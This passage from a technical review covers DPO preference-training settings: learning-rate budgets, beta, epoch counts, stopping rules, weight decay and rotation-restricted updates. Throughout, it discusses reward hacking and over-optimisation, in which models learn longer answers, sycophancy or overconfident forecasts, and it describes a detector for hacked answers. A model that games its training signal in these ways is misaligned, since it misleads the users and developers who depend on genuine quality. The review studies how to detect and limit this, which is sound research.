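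The same setting had a regret of 0.29 at 8B, which is hard to explain if model size has a smooth effect. Each setting had one training run with one random seed, so some of these swings may be due to chance. The split between the smaller and larger models looks more reliable. On chat benchmarks, the nine settings ranked in a similar order for the 0.6B and 1.7B models (a correlation of 0.70), and the three larger models also resembled one another (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between the two groups was negative.

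Settings did not transfer reliably between model families either. They ranked similarly on Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, but the correlation between their rankings on Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B was −0.67.

Changing the preference data had an equally large effect. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from the same fine-tuned models. The highest rate, 4 × 10⁻⁶, was now best at every size. Settings chosen on Dolci had a regret of 0 at 0.6B, 0.25 at 1.7B and 0.67 at 4B. At 8B and 14B, they were the worst of the nine.

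Part of this may come from the length of the runs rather than the data. One epoch of UltraFeedback takes 469 steps, fewer than a quarter as many as Dolci. At 8B and 14B, the best shared setting had a rate of 10⁻⁶ and a budget of about 0.0010 on Dolci, and a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a budget of about 0.0009 on UltraFeedback. The budgets almost match despite the different rates, as they would if S mattered more than the rate itself. This is only suggestive, because the best β also changed from 0.01 to 0.04, and all these best settings lie at the edge of the shared grid.

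### Choosing a learning rate by validation loss

Developers have to choose settings afresh for each model and dataset. Validation loss is the measure that takes the least compute to choose by, but it was a poor guide when Mahadik and colleagues tested it. Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss at each model size gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on fixed-criteria ones. At 0.6B, this method picked the worst setting for chat. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and chat quality was 0.18.

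Losses at different values of β are not comparable, so they also ranked the learning rates by loss within each β. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by overall benchmark average still ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. Implicit-reward accuracy on the training pairs can be compared across β, and its ranking of the learning rates had correlations of 0.95 at 0.6B and 1.00 at 1.7B, but between −0.40 and 0.11 at the larger sizes. All these correlations are imprecise because each β had only a few learning rates to rank. They agree with the earlier finding that loss and accuracy are poor guides to win rates in runs that differ in β, and extend it to runs that differ in learning rate.

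Short trial runs worked better. After 600 steps, about 30% of the run, the ranking of the settings on all benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. At 4B, the setting that led after 600 steps was also the best at the end. With UltraFeedback, rankings on the chat benchmarks at the same fraction of the run correlated with the final rankings at 0.65 to 0.85. In simulations based on the recorded runs, search methods that learn from earlier trials found better settings than random search when they had time for about eight full runs one after another, with two running in parallel.

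These results depend on reliable judging, and the judging was unreliable for the smallest model. Mahadik and colleagues had two language models, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, judge the same chat answers. For models of 1.7B parameters and above, the judges' rankings of the nine shared settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. For the 0.6B model, the correlation was −0.27, and on Elo ratings alone it was −0.73. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the 0.6B model's answers may be too similar for judges to tell apart. The best chat setting for that model in the table above therefore reflects only one judge's preferences.

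### Lowering β at a fixed learning rate

Two other experiments kept the learning-rate recipe the same and varied only β. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7B models, one based on Mistral and one on Llama 2 (Tulu 2), on UltraFeedback. They ran DPO for up to three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the accuracies are implicit-reward accuracies on held-out pairs:

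| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, accuracy | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | – | 8.50% | – |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 71.8% | 9.38% | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 74.4% | 9.96% | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 74.6% | 10.46% | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 75.1% | 7.86% | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 76.6% | degenerate output | 75.0% |

Both models did best at a β well below the customary 0.1, and both got worse when β was lowered a little further. With about 800 test prompts, a difference of one or two points could be chance, but the Tulu 2 model's collapse at 0.005 is too large for that. In the same analysis, lowering β increased the share of tokens whose probabilities differed greatly from the reference model's, which Liu and colleagues suggest makes the model less stable.

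*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of this in OLMo 3 7B, with all weights trained for one epoch on 209,000 Dolci pairs using AdamW and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. That rate is 2.5 times the highest in the Qwen3 8B grid and 25 times the one that gave the best chat scores in that grid. With standard DPO, the average score on eleven tests of mathematics, reasoning, code and knowledge was best at a β of about 0.02. The score dropped sharply at lower values of β, and at 0.002 the model lost almost all of its ability.

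In Kruzhilov's experiment with plain gradient descent, by contrast, lowering β from 0.002 to 0.0005 kept the model closer to its reference. The optimiser is a likely reason for the difference, since a small β does not shrink the steps in AdamW. With AdamW at a high learning rate, a low β removes a restraint on the margin without making the steps smaller to compensate.

A change to the loss prevented the collapse at the same learning rate. Dutulescu and colleagues gave less weight to tokens in the rejected answer whose gradients pointed the same way as the preferred answer's, so training lowered their probability less. With this version, the average rose to 47.8 at a β of 0.002, compared with 41.0 for standard DPO at a β of 0.1 and 39.9 before preference training. The learning rate evidently worked with the modified loss but was too high for the standard one, which lowered the probability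 of everything in the rejected answers, including the parts that were right.

### Damage or reward hacking?

A high learning rate can lower benchmark scores without any reward hacking, because steps that are too large can overwrite what a model has learned, whatever the loss function. Mahadik and colleagues saw this in the supervised fine-tuning that came before DPO, where the model only imitates example answers and has no preference signal to exploit. Of the five learning rates they tried, the highest, 5 × 10⁻⁴, gave substantially worse results at every model size. A 7B model that loses nearly all its ability in mathematics, code and general knowledge, or that produces degenerate text, has most likely been damaged in the same way.

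Some of the results look more like over-optimisation. In a preliminary experiment, Mahadik and colleagues used a search program to choose 20 settings per model size, aiming to minimise the validation loss. For the 4B model, the lowest loss came at a learning rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Among the 19 settings with complete results, that one ranked first on the fixed-criteria benchmarks but 16th on the chat benchmarks. The model gave worse answers in conversation than it did with gentler settings, but broad damage can't explain this, because it was still good at mathematics and science questions and had the lowest loss on held-out pairs. However, this is one run, and the ranking does not show whether the answers were worse than before DPO.

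The Mistral model of Liu and colleagues is a similar case. As β fell from 0.01 to 0.005, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 75.1% to 76.6% while its win rate fell from 16% to 12%. In the Tulu 2 model, accuracy and win rate both fell. Even the Mistral result shows over-optimisation at most, and it does not show what the model had learned to exploit. Longer responses, the most familiar exploit, are a less likely explanation because these win rates already correct for length.

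## How many epochs are safe, and how is a stopping point chosen?

The learning-rate budget depends on the rate and the number of steps, which developers usually set by choosing how many epochs to run. Most published DPO recipes use one to three epochs, but no number in that range is safe for every model and dataset. In the summarisation experiments, quality peaked well before the end of the first epoch, while some other runs were still improving in the fourth.

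### What published recipes use

*OLMo* (2024), the report on an open 7B model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three epochs of DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the series, lists one. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes one-epoch trial runs for SmolLM3, a 3B model trained with a variant of DPO. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained two 14B models for longer, until their accuracy levelled off. The table also includes the original DPO defaults and the Qwen3 experiments of Mahadik and colleagues. A dash means the source does not list the setting with the others.

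| Model | Learning rate | β | Epochs | Weight decay | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO defaults, 2023 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | – | – | RMSprop |
| OLMo 7B, 2024 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Phi-4 14B, 2025 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (LoRA) | 0.1 | levels off at 5 | – | AdamW |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2025 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (LoRA) | 0.1 | levels off at 4 | – | AdamW |
| SmolLM3 3B, 2025 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1 in trial runs | – | – |
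| OLMo 3 7B, 2025 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 (length-normalised) | 1 | – | AdamW |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, 2026 | best from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ | best from 0.01 to 0.04 | 1 | 0 | AdamW |

The OLMo 3 row comes from Blank and colleagues, who kept that model's training setup for their sycophancy experiments. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the OLMo version of the loss divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length before multiplying it by β. For two 500-token answers, the row's β of 5 therefore has the same effect as a β of 0.01 in standard DPO.

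Few of these recipes justify their number of epochs. The first OLMo's DPO settings came from Tülu 2, and OLMo 3's single epoch came from Tülu 3. The OLMo 3 team does explain that it used two epochs for supervised fine-tuning to avoid overfitting. Hugging Face used its one-epoch runs to compare loss functions and settings. In supervised fine-tuning, it usually ran trials for one epoch to save time, then found that five epochs raised the average score by a few points.

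The OLMo 3 team found early stopping important for good results in preference training, so they tuned the size of the dataset along with the learning rate. With the number of epochs fixed at one, using fewer pairs stops training earlier.

### Runs longer than one epoch

One early test favours short runs. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained a model with DPO for up to three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, mainly with a β of 0.1, and evaluated it on held-out data every half epoch. Validation loss was lowest, and accuracy highest, at the end of the first epoch. Reward was slightly higher after half an epoch than after a full one.

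This does not quite show that a one-epoch run is best, because a checkpoint from a longer run has followed a different learning-rate schedule. With 10% warm-up and linear decay, the learning rate summed over all steps in the first epoch of a three-epoch run is about 1.5 times the sum for a complete one-epoch run with the same peak rate. The rate is also still high at the end of that first epoch, when a one-epoch run would have reduced it to zero.

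Other results count against a universal limit of one or two epochs. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) got its best result with three epochs, raising the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%. However, its modified DPO loss normalises for length, changes the reference model and gives pairs different weights, so the result does not show that three epochs of standard DPO would be safe.

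Turtel and colleagues did use standard DPO. They had Phi-4 14B and DeepSeek-R1 14B forecast the outcomes of yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, twice per question. The preferred response in each pair was the one whose forecast was closer to the actual outcome. They trained LoRA adapters on the resulting 9,427 pairs. Accuracy levelled off at the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and the fourth for DeepSeek-R1.

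The models were tested on 2,300 later questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Training improved Phi-4's score from 0.221 to 0.200 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.212 to 0.197. Training on randomly labelled pairs gave 0.214 for Phi-4 and 0.212 for DeepSeek-R1, so most of the improvement came from the labels.

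A model has less to gain from length or style in forecasting than in chat, because the label depends only on the final number, but reward hacking is still possible. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 95% will be closer to the outcome than one of 70% in seven cases out of ten, so the preference labels favour the 95% forecast. But its expected Brier score is worse, at 0.27 compared with 0.21 for the 70% forecast. A model that learned this preference too strongly would become overconfident.

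The trained models' forecasts did become bolder. The share of questions on which Phi-4's Brier score was below 0.05, meaning a confident and correct forecast, rose from 21% to 36%. The share above 0.5, meaning a badly wrong forecast, rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. The improvements outweighed the added errors when Turtel and colleagues stopped training, but the loss function does not guarantee that this would have remained true with more training.

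### Why an epoch is a poor unit

An epoch is a different amount of training in each experiment. The shortest epoch here is in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which used HelpSteer2, a small set of human preferences. The longest is in an OLMo 2 run from the paper on learning-rate transfer.

| Model and data | Pairs | Batch size | Steps per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
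| Llama 3.2 1B, HelpSteer2 | 6,766 | 128 | 52 |
| Qwen3, UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 128 | 469 |
| Pythia, Reddit summaries | 92,000 | 128 | about 720 |
| Qwen3, Dolci | 259,000 | 128 | about 2,030 |
| OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 preference data | 24,000 | 8 | 3,000 |

The last epoch has almost 60 times as many steps as the first. Phi-4's five training epochs are hard to place on this scale because each step used either 8 pairs or, if each of the eight GPUs processed its own batch, 64. The run therefore took either about 5,900 steps or about 740. In the second case, all five epochs together had fewer steps than a single epoch on Dolci.

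Counting steps is better than counting epochs, but it still ignores the learning rate. At a peak rate of 10⁻⁶, one epoch of the HelpSteer2 run has a learning-rate budget of about 0.00004, while one epoch on Dolci has about 0.001, roughly 24 times as much. Learning rates vary just as widely. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned its DPO learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, so an epoch at those rates has at most a tenth of the budget it would have at OLMo 3's rate.

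A one-epoch limit therefore allows more training, and more side effects, as datasets grow. In Blank and colleagues' one-epoch runs, sycophancy rose with the number of pairs, yet every run would seem cautious if judged only by its number of epochs.

The end of the first epoch does matter in one respect, because pairs then start to repeat. Until then, every batch is new to the model, so its loss before the model trains on it is close to a validation loss. Afterwards, the training loss can fall because the model has memorised particular pairs. Stopping after one epoch prevents this memorisation, but not over-optimisation.

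The implicit-reward margin and the KL divergence measure how a run has changed the model, unlike steps and learning rates, which are only inputs to the run. A developer comparing two runs, or repeating a good one on a larger dataset, therefore learns more from the margin and the divergence than from the number of epochs.

### Stopping by validation loss

The usual stopping rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Lin and colleagues did this, as did Liu and colleagues in their experiments on β. The rule doesn't require generating new answers or having a judge score them. Checkpoints from one run also share the same β, so the rule avoids comparing losses across different values of β, which would not be valid.

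But validation loss depends on how confident the model is as well as on how often it is right. Suppose that a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly throughout training, and that its implicit-reward margin has the same size on every pair, positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong:

| Size of margin βΔ | Accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | – | 0.69 |
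| 0.5 | 75% | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.80 |

The loss is lowest when the model's confidence, σ(βΔ), matches its accuracy of 0.75. Above that, the loss rises because the wrong pairs add more loss than the right pairs remove. Real margins vary between pairs, but the same effect occurs.

In this example, stopping at the lowest validation loss means stopping when βΔ is 1.1, which is a margin Δ of 11 if β is 0.1 and 110 if β is 0.01. The rule therefore limits the margin indirectly, and loosely when β is low. The limit depends on β and on how predictable the labels are, and neither determines when the model's own answers are best.

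The rule can choose a checkpoint that is too late or too early. In Lin and colleagues' run, it chose one half an epoch after a checkpoint with a slightly higher reward. They suggest that the reward for a model's written answers may not track its accuracy in ranking answers, because the theory equates the two only when training reaches an exact optimum. In other runs, the loss might rise because the model is overconfident on a few pairs, even while its answers are still improving.

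*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) concludes that early stopping on validation loss is unreliable because the loss is only a loose proxy for answer quality. Mahadik and colleagues' results for choosing a learning rate support this conclusion. Barla and colleagues therefore propose a changed algorithm, PEPO, which trains several adapters on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which all of them assign high probability.

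A clear rise in validation loss is still a useful warning. It suggests memorisation or overconfidence and is a good reason to inspect the model, but if the loss keeps falling, that is weak evidence that training should continue.

### Judging answers during training

Developers can still use early stopping despite the weakness of validation loss, because they can monitor quality directly. They can pause training at regular intervals, have the model answer a fixed set of held-out prompts and get a judge to score the answers.

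Generating and judging new answers during training gives up some of DPO's simplicity, but it adds little text. A hundred steps with a batch size of 128 pairs use 25,600 answers, so generating 256 new ones adds 1%. Generation is slower per token than training, and a strong judge costs money, but checking a run ten times takes only 2,560 judgements.

Testing a model every few hundred steps can prevent a long, wasted training run. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4B parameters and above on groups of good and bad answers instead of single pairs, and tested them on mathematics every 100 steps. One of their losses compares the average implicit reward of the good answers with that of the bad ones. When they trained OLMo 3 7B with this loss at an ordinary learning rate of 10⁻⁶, without an added term that keeps the good answers probable, its score fell from 38.2 at step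 200 to zero by step 1,139.

The learning-rate study on OLMo 2 measured held-out loss every 2,048 steps, which is about two thirds of an epoch. That may be enough for comparing learning rates, but it would miss a peak in quality as early as the one in the Pythia runs.

Small differences between checkpoints are harder to see than a collapse to zero. If the comparisons are independent and the win rates are near 50%, each checkpoint needs about 2,100 comparisons for a gap of 3 percentage points to exceed the margin of error. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this number somewhat.

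Choosing the checkpoint with the best of many noisy scores also makes it look better than it is. If ten equally good checkpoints are each tested independently on 256 prompts, the highest win rate will be about 5 percentage points too high on average. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test on prompts that weren't used to choose it. A developer can also avoid reacting to noise by stopping only after several checks in a row show a decline.

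The best stopping point also depends on what the judge measures. Leng and colleagues chose checkpoints by their mathematics scores, which take little compute and are hard to inflate with style but are a weak measure of conversational ability. For each model, they then reported the better of the chosen checkpoint and the last one, which partly guards against a bad choice but biases the result slightly upward.

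After DPO, OLMo 3 Think 7B, the reasoning version of that model, scored higher on 11 of 17 benchmarks and lower on six. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 43.9% to 50.6%, and its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 57.6% to 62.7%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 77.9% to 75.9%. A developer who cared mainly about precise instructions might have preferred an earlier checkpoint or a different dataset. The OLMo 3 team chose among candidates using all the benchmarks, then informally judged each one's behaviour on a series of test questions.

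The judge also has to be able to detect the shortcuts the model may be learning. Tracking average length and a length-corrected win rate helps if the judge favours long answers, but detecting a rise in sycophancy would need a separate test.

### A limit on KL divergence or margin

Another rule is to stop when the model has moved a set distance from its reference. Estimating the KL divergence requires new answers from the current model but no judge. Tracking the margin Δ takes even less compute, because the program already calculates it for every training pair.

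A margin limit and a KL limit can stop training at different points. In the earlier three-answer example, a margin limit would not distinguish model A from model B, while a KL limit could stop training before it reached model B.

Neither quantity has a natural threshold. A developer could find one by running a pilot, judging answers at several KL divergences and noting where quality peaks. Later runs on similar data could stop at that divergence without a judge. Gao and colleagues found that the peak hardly moved with the size of the language model, which gives some support for this approach, but their result depended on a fixed reward model. In DPO, the peak may shift with the model or dataset.

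Some methods have a built-in limit on the margin, such as the target in IPO. Barla and colleagues' theoretical analysis allows only models whose implicit-reward margin stays within twice the largest possible true reward. Standard DPO has no such limit, but a stopping rule based on the margin would add one.

### Detecting hacked answers

A detector would look for signs of reward hacking in the answers themselves. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one for reinforcement learning. Its reward model is trained to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, h, keeping what helps predict preferences and discarding as much else as possible. In this compressed form, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently far from the supervised fine-tuned model's answers.

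They measure how far with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average of h over the fine-tuned model's answers and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how those answers vary. Dividing by the variation means that a large difference counts for less in a direction where ordinary answers already differ a lot. If the ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each answer gets a p-value. With only two numbers in h, for example, an answer with a D² above 9.2 would have a p-value below 0.01.

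The detector flags answers below such a threshold and reports their share of the total. At a threshold of 0.01, it would flag about 1% of ordinary answers by chance. A growing share during training suggests that hacking is getting worse. Miao and colleagues propose using this share to tune settings and decide when to stop training. They found the outlier pattern in four language models across 15 datasets.

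Their tests used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, so they do not show that the detector works for DPO. Using it with DPO would require training a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid. An outlier may also be a good answer, since successful training should make some answers differ from the old ones. Conversely, a model could become slightly more long-winded or agreeable without producing outliers.

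### Averaging weights instead of choosing a checkpoint

Developers can also train past the likely best point and then move part of the way back. If θ₀ stands for the weights before preference training and θ for those afterwards, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − a)θ₀ + aθ

for some a between 0 and 1. They can try several values of a without any further training.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping and other methods on a 3B model. They trained it by rejection sampling, repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own highest-scoring answers. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension. Early stopping preserved more of these abilities but gave up some reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off at almost every setting.

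*SmolLM3* (2025) describes how Hugging Face averaged several preference-trained checkpoints, then combined the result with an earlier model at weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This restored the model's ability to handle long texts, which had declined mainly because of an earlier training stage. Averaging can recover lost abilities, but it shrinks useful changes along with harmful ones, and a shortcut the model learned early may survive in weaker form.

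## What does weight decay do in preference training?

Weight decay barely changes the weights at the learning rates used for DPO, and in full fine-tuning it doesn't pull them towards the reference model. It therefore doesn't have the same effect as averaging, which moves a trained model part of the way back towards its reference.

### How much the weights shrink

AdamW's weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Over a run, these factors multiply to about e^(−λS), where S is the learning-rate budget (the sum of the learning rates over all steps). When λS is small, decay shrinks the weights by a fraction of about λS.

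The table works this out for two invented but typical runs at a constant learning rate:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Decay coefficient λ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Steps | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Shrinkage from decay | 0.005% | 3% |
| Resulting shift in a weight of 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.0006 |
| Largest shift from gradient steps | about 0.0005 | about 0.6 |

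Decay looks much stronger in the LoRA run, but the gradient steps are also much larger. At each step, decay moves a weight by ηλ|w|, while a steady gradient moves it by about η. The ratio of decay to gradient movement is therefore about λ|w|, regardless of the learning rate or the length of the run. For a weight of 0.02, this ratio is 1/500 in the first run and 1/1,000 in the second.

Most gradients are less steady than this. If a gradient changed sign at random from step to step, 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning would typically move the weight by about 0.000016, which is still 16 times the shift from decay.

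*Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes standard decay as implicitly optimising a regularised or constrained objective. The constraint is loose here, as the ratio above shows. Decay can cancel a steady gradient only once |w| reaches 1/λ. When λ is 0.1, that threshold is 10, which is 500 times a weight of 0.02.

Rounding can remove this small effect. 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With PyTorch's default λ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the factor 1 − ηλ rounds to exactly 1, so weight decay has no effect.

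Plain gradient descent would give a different result, because it doesn't rescale small gradients. In Kruzhilov's runs with a β of 0.01, the average gradient for a single weight started at about 0.00008. With a λ of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 would get a pull of 0.002 towards zero, more than 20 times that gradient.

### What decay pulls towards

In full fine-tuning, let w₀ be a weight's value in the reference model and d its change since then. Each step of decay subtracts

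ηλ(w₀ + d) = ηλw₀ + ηλd

Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to w₀ + d, where w₀ is the weight's reference value and d is the change DPO has made to it. Only the d term pulls the weight back to its reference value. The w₀ term pulls it towards zero regardless of what DPO has changed. If w₀ is 0.02 and d is 0.0005, the w₀ term makes up about 98% of the decay. At the first step d is zero, so decay can only move the model away from its reference.

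With LoRA, the result depends on where the adapter came from:

| What DPO trains | What decay pulls towards | Is that the reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | A network with every weight at zero | No |
| A fresh adapter on the supervised fine-tuned model | The supervised fine-tuned model | Yes |
| The adapter left over from supervised fine-tuning | The model before supervised fine-tuning | No |

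In the last case, the product BA holds everything the model learned in supervised fine-tuning. If decay shrinks A and B by 3% each, BA shrinks by about 6%, so decay by itself would undo about 6% of that learning. Developers can avoid this by merging the old adapter into the model's weights and training a new one.

Even with a fresh adapter, weight decay not only shrinks the change but also favours one concentrated in a few directions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier result about pairs of matrices that a network multiplies together. An L2 penalty on the two matrices is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values, which measure how strongly the product acts in each direction. In the simplest case, the product of two numbers a and b, the penalty (a² + b²)/2 for a given ab is smallest when a and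 b are equal in size, and it then equals |ab|. Decay favours a few directions because such a penalty pushes small singular values towards zero as strongly as large ones.

The same should be roughly true of the product BA in LoRA, though AdamW's decay is not exactly an L2 penalty. The effect is probably slight at ordinary settings. Han and colleagues found that a decay of 0.1 throughout pretraining left the corresponding attention matrices close to full rank.

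### No direct test in DPO

No published experiment appears to vary weight decay alone in DPO or a close relative. Studies that tune DPO usually vary the learning rate and β. Mahadik and colleagues kept everything else fixed within each sweep. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports sweeps of only those two settings for a paraphrase-detection task. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used no weight decay in any of its DPO runs. Such studies show that DPO can work without weight decay, but they don't test what adding it would change.

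The nearest experiment, by Han and colleagues, used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. They fine-tuned four versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on two reasoning datasets, combining weight decay values of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 with three learning rates and three batch sizes, for a total of 216 fine-tuned models. But they analysed how weight decay in pretraining affected the results, and did not isolate the effect of weight decay during fine-tuning.

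Comparing weight decays of 0 and 0.1 in DPO would probably show very little difference. In the full fine-tuning example, a decay of 0.1 directly shrinks the weights by 0.005%, and any difference in win rate would be hard to separate from the variation between random seeds. Shrinking the weights by even 1% in that run would require a λ of 20.

### Why results from pretraining do not carry over

Much more is known about weight decay in pretraining, where it can make a large difference. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tests it on ordinary language models with 1 billion parameters. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens, decay brought no benefit, and the model converged faster without it. When training repeated the data over many epochs, removing decay severely worsened both validation loss and benchmark scores.

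*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that weight decay helps with repeated data, at values far above the usual 0.1. The best value was 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters trained for 16 epochs, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion parameters trained for 8 epochs.

The same weight decay coefficient has a much larger effect in pretraining than in fine-tuning, so it doesn't follow that DPO needs decay whenever it runs for more than one epoch. One of Han and colleagues' OLMo 2 models trained for about 14,300 steps with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Over that run, a decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight's starting value by about 27%, and a decay of 1.0 shrinks it by about 96%. In the full fine-tuning example, the shrinkage was 0.005%.

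One could raise λ to compensate. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier work that suggests keeping the product of learning rate and decay constant. To match the OLMo 2 run with a decay of 0.1, a DPO run with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would need a λ of 80. Over 1,000 steps, that would shrink every weight by about 4%.

Applying pretraining's weight decay to DPO could do harm. Pretraining starts from random weights, so little is lost when decay shrinks them, but DPO starts from weights that already hold everything the model has learned. Decay also helps with repeated data by reducing overfitting, whereas over-optimisation in DPO often begins before any pair has been repeated.

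Han and colleagues' main finding is that models pretrained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 did better after supervised fine-tuning, sometimes even when their pretraining loss was slightly worse. They attribute this to plasticity, meaning that the model adapts more readily to new training. They did not test preference training, where a more plastic model might also pick up shortcuts more readily.

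### Decay towards the starting weights

In full fine-tuning, a simple change would make weight decay pull each weight towards its reference value, w₀, instead of towards zero. Each step would subtract ηλ(w − w₀) instead of ηλw, so the pull would be zero at w₀ and grow as the weight moved away. Han and colleagues list a similar technique, pulling weights towards their initial values, among ways to keep a network able to learn new tasks. That goal differs from limiting reward hacking, and none of the DPO experiments described so far tested this form of decay.

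The coefficient λ would have to be far larger than usual to limit the change d. With AdamW and a steady gradient, d would grow until it reached 1/λ, so holding it to 0.0001 would take a λ of 10,000. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, each step would then remove 0.5% of the change so far, enough to matter within a few hundred steps.

Such a penalty would still measure only how far the weights have moved. Two weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on what the model writes, and KL divergence would reflect that difference.

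### Restricting updates to rotations

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, restrict the form of the change instead of its size. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a neuron and suppose that some of the model's knowledge lies in the angles between neurons. To measure how closely the neurons point in the same directions, they use hyperspherical energy:

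HE = sum over all i ≠ j of 1 / ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖

where ŵᵢ is neuron i scaled to length 1. Two neurons at right angles have an energy of 1.4, and two that are 30 degrees apart have an energy of 3.9. In the layers Yang and colleagues examined, supervised fine-tuning lowered the energy and DPO raised it, more so at lower values of β. They take this as a cause of reward hacking, though the measurements show only that the two occur together.

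RoPO keeps the DPO loss but lets training change a weight matrix only by rotating all the neurons together, which preserves the angles between them, and by changing each neuron's length. Weight decay multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it leaves the angles as they are and cannot reverse a distortion of them caused by the gradient steps.

They trained 7- to 13-billion-parameter models for one epoch on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare the answers with GPT-4's. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

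| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-weighted win rate | Average length | MT-Bench, length-weighted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4.2% | 790 | 12.8% | 808 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 10.2% | 1,347 | 14.8% | 1,591 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 9.3% | 1,194 | 13.8% | 1,390 |
| DPO with LoRA | 10.0% | 962 | 16.0% | 920 |
| RoPO | 13.5% | 1,042 | 24.0% | 970 |

The length-weighted win rate is the ordinary win rate multiplied by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to the model's. Reversing this weighting with the average lengths shows that RoPO and standard DPO had almost the same ordinary win rates on both benchmarks. RoPO's advantage in the table therefore comes almost entirely from its answers, which were shorter than standard DPO's by 23% on AlpacaEval 2 and 39% on MT-Bench. This is still useful, since length is the best-documented shortcut in DPO. LoRA also shortened the answers,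 but its ordinary win rates were about a third lower than standard DPO's.

RoPO also preserved earlier learning slightly better than standard DPO. Yang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B on eight commonsense tasks, reaching an average accuracy of 85.0%, and then trained it on instructions and preferences. Average accuracy on the commonsense tasks ended at 83.8% with standard DPO and 85.4% with RoPO. It stayed at 85.0% with LoRA, so preserving the angles was not necessary to avoid the loss.

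The best evidence that the angles matter comes from the first version of the work, *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024). They compared RoPO with a variant that had the same number of trainable weights but did not preserve the angles between neurons. The variant's length-weighted win rates were 2.5 points lower on average across two models and three benchmarks. Restricting RoPO further by removing half of the rotations lowered win rates by 6.8 points, and they concluded that the model could no longer learn to follow instructions well.

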